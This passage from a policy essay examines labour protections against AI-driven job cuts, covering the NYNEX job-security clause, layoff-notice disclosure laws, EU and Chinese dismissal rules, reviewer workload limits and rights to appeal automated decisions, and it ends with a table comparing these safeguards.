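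NYNEX's contract also required the employer to classify the cause of every surplus of workers, but that classification determined whether layoffs were allowed, and the union could challenge a false one before an arbitrator. In New York, the employer's answer changes nothing for the workers, and they have no procedure for disputing it. Attaching consequences to the answer would give somebody a reason to check it, but would not make employers more candid, since Verizon had an incentive to call its layoffs external and did so.

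Other governments are extending disclosure requirements anyway. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, counts three states with such rules. California's governor signed one of them, SB 951, on 30 September 2026. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, employers must disclose more when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, but the size of layoff covered, the 60-day notice period and the penalties stay the same.

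New York's legislature went further in June by passing the AI Labor Information Act. The act would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). These reports could reveal reduced hiring, which layoff notices don't cover. In late August, supporters were still urging Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the act, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

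US Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a similar federal rule in November 2025. Their AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require large companies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off, and how many positions they had decided not to fill, because of AI. Researchers would benefit most from the rule. It would not directly save jobs, and its figures would be only as accurate as the reasons employers gave for their decisions.

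### Consultation and dismissal law elsewhere

European Union law requires an employer planning collective redundancies to consult workers' representatives first, with a view to reaching an agreement. The employer must tell them its reasons and how many jobs it plans to cut, and discuss ways to avoid the cuts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2005 that an employer cannot give notice of dismissal until this consultation has ended. The representatives cannot veto the decision, but unlike American clerks without a union, they learn the employer's reasons while the decision can still change.

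Works councils, which employees elect to represent them, have additional rights over new technology in several countries. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend new AI tools because it had begun using them before its works council had finished its consultation. The company called this a pilot, but the court treated it as a deployment. In Germany, works councils can block software that lets an employer monitor staff, until the two sides agree on terms. But in January 2024 a Hamburg court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they did there. These rights can delay a system and improve the terms on which staff use it, but they give a council much less power over a decision to employ fewer people.

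The EU's AI Act has a similar limit. Its employment rules would not apply to software that settles insurance claims, because that software makes no decisions about the clerks it replaces. The rules cover AI that an employer uses to recruit, promote, dismiss or monitor people, or to allocate tasks according to their behaviour, all of which the Act classes as high-risk. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system, and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties have had little chance to be tested, because they were originally due to begin in August 2026, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

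China has come closest to the NYNEX rule, through its ordinary law on dismissal. In December 2025 Beijing's labour authorities publicised an arbitration over the dismissal of a man who had collected map data by hand until his employer switched to AI and abolished his department. Chinese law allows dismissal after a "major change in objective circumstances", and the company argued that AI was such a change. The arbitrators rejected this argument because the company had chosen to adopt the technology and could have foreseen the consequences. In 2026 a court in Hangzhou took a similar view of an employer that dismissed a man for refusing a large pay cut after AI took over his work.

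These rulings distinguish, as Das did, between what happens to a company and what it decides to do. They also cover workers without a union contract. But they do not bind other Chinese courts as a precedent would in the United States, and each worker has to bring a case. A worker who wins can ask for the job back or take double the normal severance pay. If most take the money, the rule makes replacing people with AI more expensive without preventing it.

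### Contract terms on AI

An arbitrator has enforced one set of AI clauses in the United States. The journalists' contract at the news company Politico required 60 days' notice of AI that would materially affect their jobs, and human oversight of AI used in gathering news. In late 2025 the arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken the contract by using AI to summarize live political events and to write reports for subscribers. The case shows that a union can enforce terms on notice and quality while a technology is still new. Nobody had lost a job, so the case did not test whether such terms prevent layoffs.

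The AI terms that performers have negotiated since 2023, mainly on consent and pay, would not prevent layoffs either. A clause modelled on NYNEX's would prevent them, but unions rarely obtain one. Keefe and Batt note that the CWA's other 1995 contracts with the regional telephone companies did not limit job cuts. NYNEX agreed to its clause three years after it began repairing relations with its unions, which had struck for four months in 1989, and it was rich enough to pay for the voluntary departures.

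A new clause should also cover later versions of an AI system and people hired after the contract begins. To protect the number of jobs, it would have to set a minimum staffing level or require the employer to fill vacancies. Employers would resist such a term most strongly, because they would have to keep jobs they might have no work for.

### Employers' objections

Employers say that job protections cost too much, slow down useful technology and depend on terms that nobody can define. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledged that workers' involvement could slow the introduction of technology, and that protections won by unions could make American companies less competitive.

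NYNEX's forecasts suggest that a process-change clause can be affordable. The company expected to spend about $2 billion on voluntary departures and to save $1.7 billion a year once the restructuring was complete. At that rate, it would have recovered the money in little more than a year, though not all the savings came from union jobs. A company that is losing money may be unable to afford this. Verizon argued in 2003 that weaker protection would save jobs in the long run by helping it compete. Its later staff cuts don't show whether it was right, because landline telephones were in decline regardless of the contract.

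There is better evidence that restricting dismissals discourages hiring. In 2006, the economists David Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab estimated that American state courts reduced the share of people in work by 0.8% to 1.7% when they began treating employers' informal promises of job security as binding. The largest short-term effects were on women, younger people and the less educated. The rulings applied to whole states, so a clause negotiated at one company may have a different effect. But lawmakers who wanted to extend the NYNEX rule to everyone would have to consider the possible harm to young people.

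The evidence on delay is mixed. US West's trials delayed the credit program but produced a better one, while the year spent on the broader job produced a design that executives refused to pay for. Delay matters more with fast-improving AI than it did in 1993. An employer could reduce it by agreeing on the tests a system must pass and applying them to each new version without renegotiating.

Definitions cause trouble for laws that cover many employers. The phrase on New York's form, "technological innovation or automation", could include a new spreadsheet. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on automated employment decisions in October 2025, he objected that it would impose notification duties even for harmless tools. But the parties to a contract can manage with an imperfect definition if someone can interpret it. NYNEX's negotiators did not foresee every external event,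 but Das still settled the dispute about seven months after the layoffs.

### Evidence, checking and appeals

No law or contract described so far makes an employer measure how many people it needs before it cuts jobs. The nearest equivalents apply only afterwards. Das required Verizon to identify the work that had disappeared, and Commonwealth Bank withdrew its cuts after its union challenged the number of calls. Employers could avoid such disputes by giving workers' representatives the results of a trial before announcing how many jobs they will cut. A contract could require this and let an arbitrator suspend layoffs until the employer complies. The CWA's 2002 request for a ruling before the layoffs would have had the same effect if granted, and 2,312 people would not have spent seven months without their jobs.

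Rules on how many people must remain to check AI output after a job cut are even less developed. The AI Act would require employers to give competent people authority over high-risk systems, but it does not limit how many cases each person handles. Competence does not help much if ten clerks have to approve 4,000 drafts a day. There is a precedent for a stricter rule in California, which has limited the number of patients per hospital nurse since 2004. A 2010 study led by Linda Aiken found that nurses there cared for about one patient fewer on average than nurses in two states without such limits. A limit on AI-drafted decisions per reviewer would work in the same way, if a regulator could inspect the records. It would also reduce the savings from replacing staff, so employers are unlikely to adopt it unless they are required to.

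People subject to automated decisions have stronger rights in Europe than in most of the United States. Under the EU's data protection law, someone significantly affected by a decision made entirely by a machine can usually demand that a person review it. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam considered the cases of Uber drivers whose accounts the company had closed after software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement was little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that even a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. An insurer whose clerks approve every AI draft in 72 seconds could therefore struggle to claim that a person made the decision.

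The bill that Newsom vetoed would have given Californian workers a comparable right by forbidding employers to rely on software alone to discipline or dismiss them. Its sponsor introduced a revised version, SB 947, in 2026. From January 2027, separate California privacy rules will require many businesses to let people either opt out of automated decisions such as dismissal or appeal to a person who can overturn them. The rules do not apply if a person with real authority already makes the decision, so their value will depend on how strictly regulators judge whether that authority is real.

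Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer who runs an HR company, told Giella that employers still had to answer for the outcome when they bought the software from a vendor, although American courts were also allowing claims against vendors to proceed. Someone harmed by a decision may therefore have two companies to pursue, each with a reason to blame the other. Appealing to a named employee who can reverse the decision would be much faster than suing either company.

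The table sets each of the critics' charges against the safeguard that bears most directly on it.

| Charge | Safeguard | Who can enforce it | Tested? | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned work leads to mass layoffs | Process-change clause | The union, through arbitration | Yes. Verizon reinstated 2,312 people in New York and applied the ruling elsewhere | Allows buyouts and unfilled vacancies, and later excluded new hires |
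| Technology is an excuse for cuts made for other reasons | Staffing evidence that workers' representatives see before a cut | A union or works council, if a contract or law gives it access | Partly. Verizon and Commonwealth Bank had to defend their reasons only after acting | No general duty to measure the work first |
| Employers hide why they are cutting jobs | AI question on layoff notices | The state labour department | Yes, in New York, where no company reported AI or automation in the first year | Workers cannot dispute the answer, and it does not affect the layoffs |
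| Executives impose worse jobs from above | Joint redesign with a promise of no layoffs | The union, while the promise lasts | Yes. US West's staff improved their work, but executives abandoned the new job design | The promise must bind top executives |
| Managers tighten control over the remaining staff | Consultation on new systems and limits on monitoring | Works councils, unions and courts | Yes, in France and Germany and in Verizon's contract of 2000 | Weak or absent for most American workers without a union |
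| The remaining staff have too much work to check the system | Limit on cases per reviewer | A regulator or union | Not for AI, though California enforces a similar rule for nurses | The AI Act requires competent reviewers but not enough of them |
| Nobody corrects errors that harm outsiders | Appeal to a person who can reverse the decision | The affected person, through a court or data protection regulator | Yes, in Europe, where judges rejected Uber's symbolic reviews | The person must know about the decision and complain in time |
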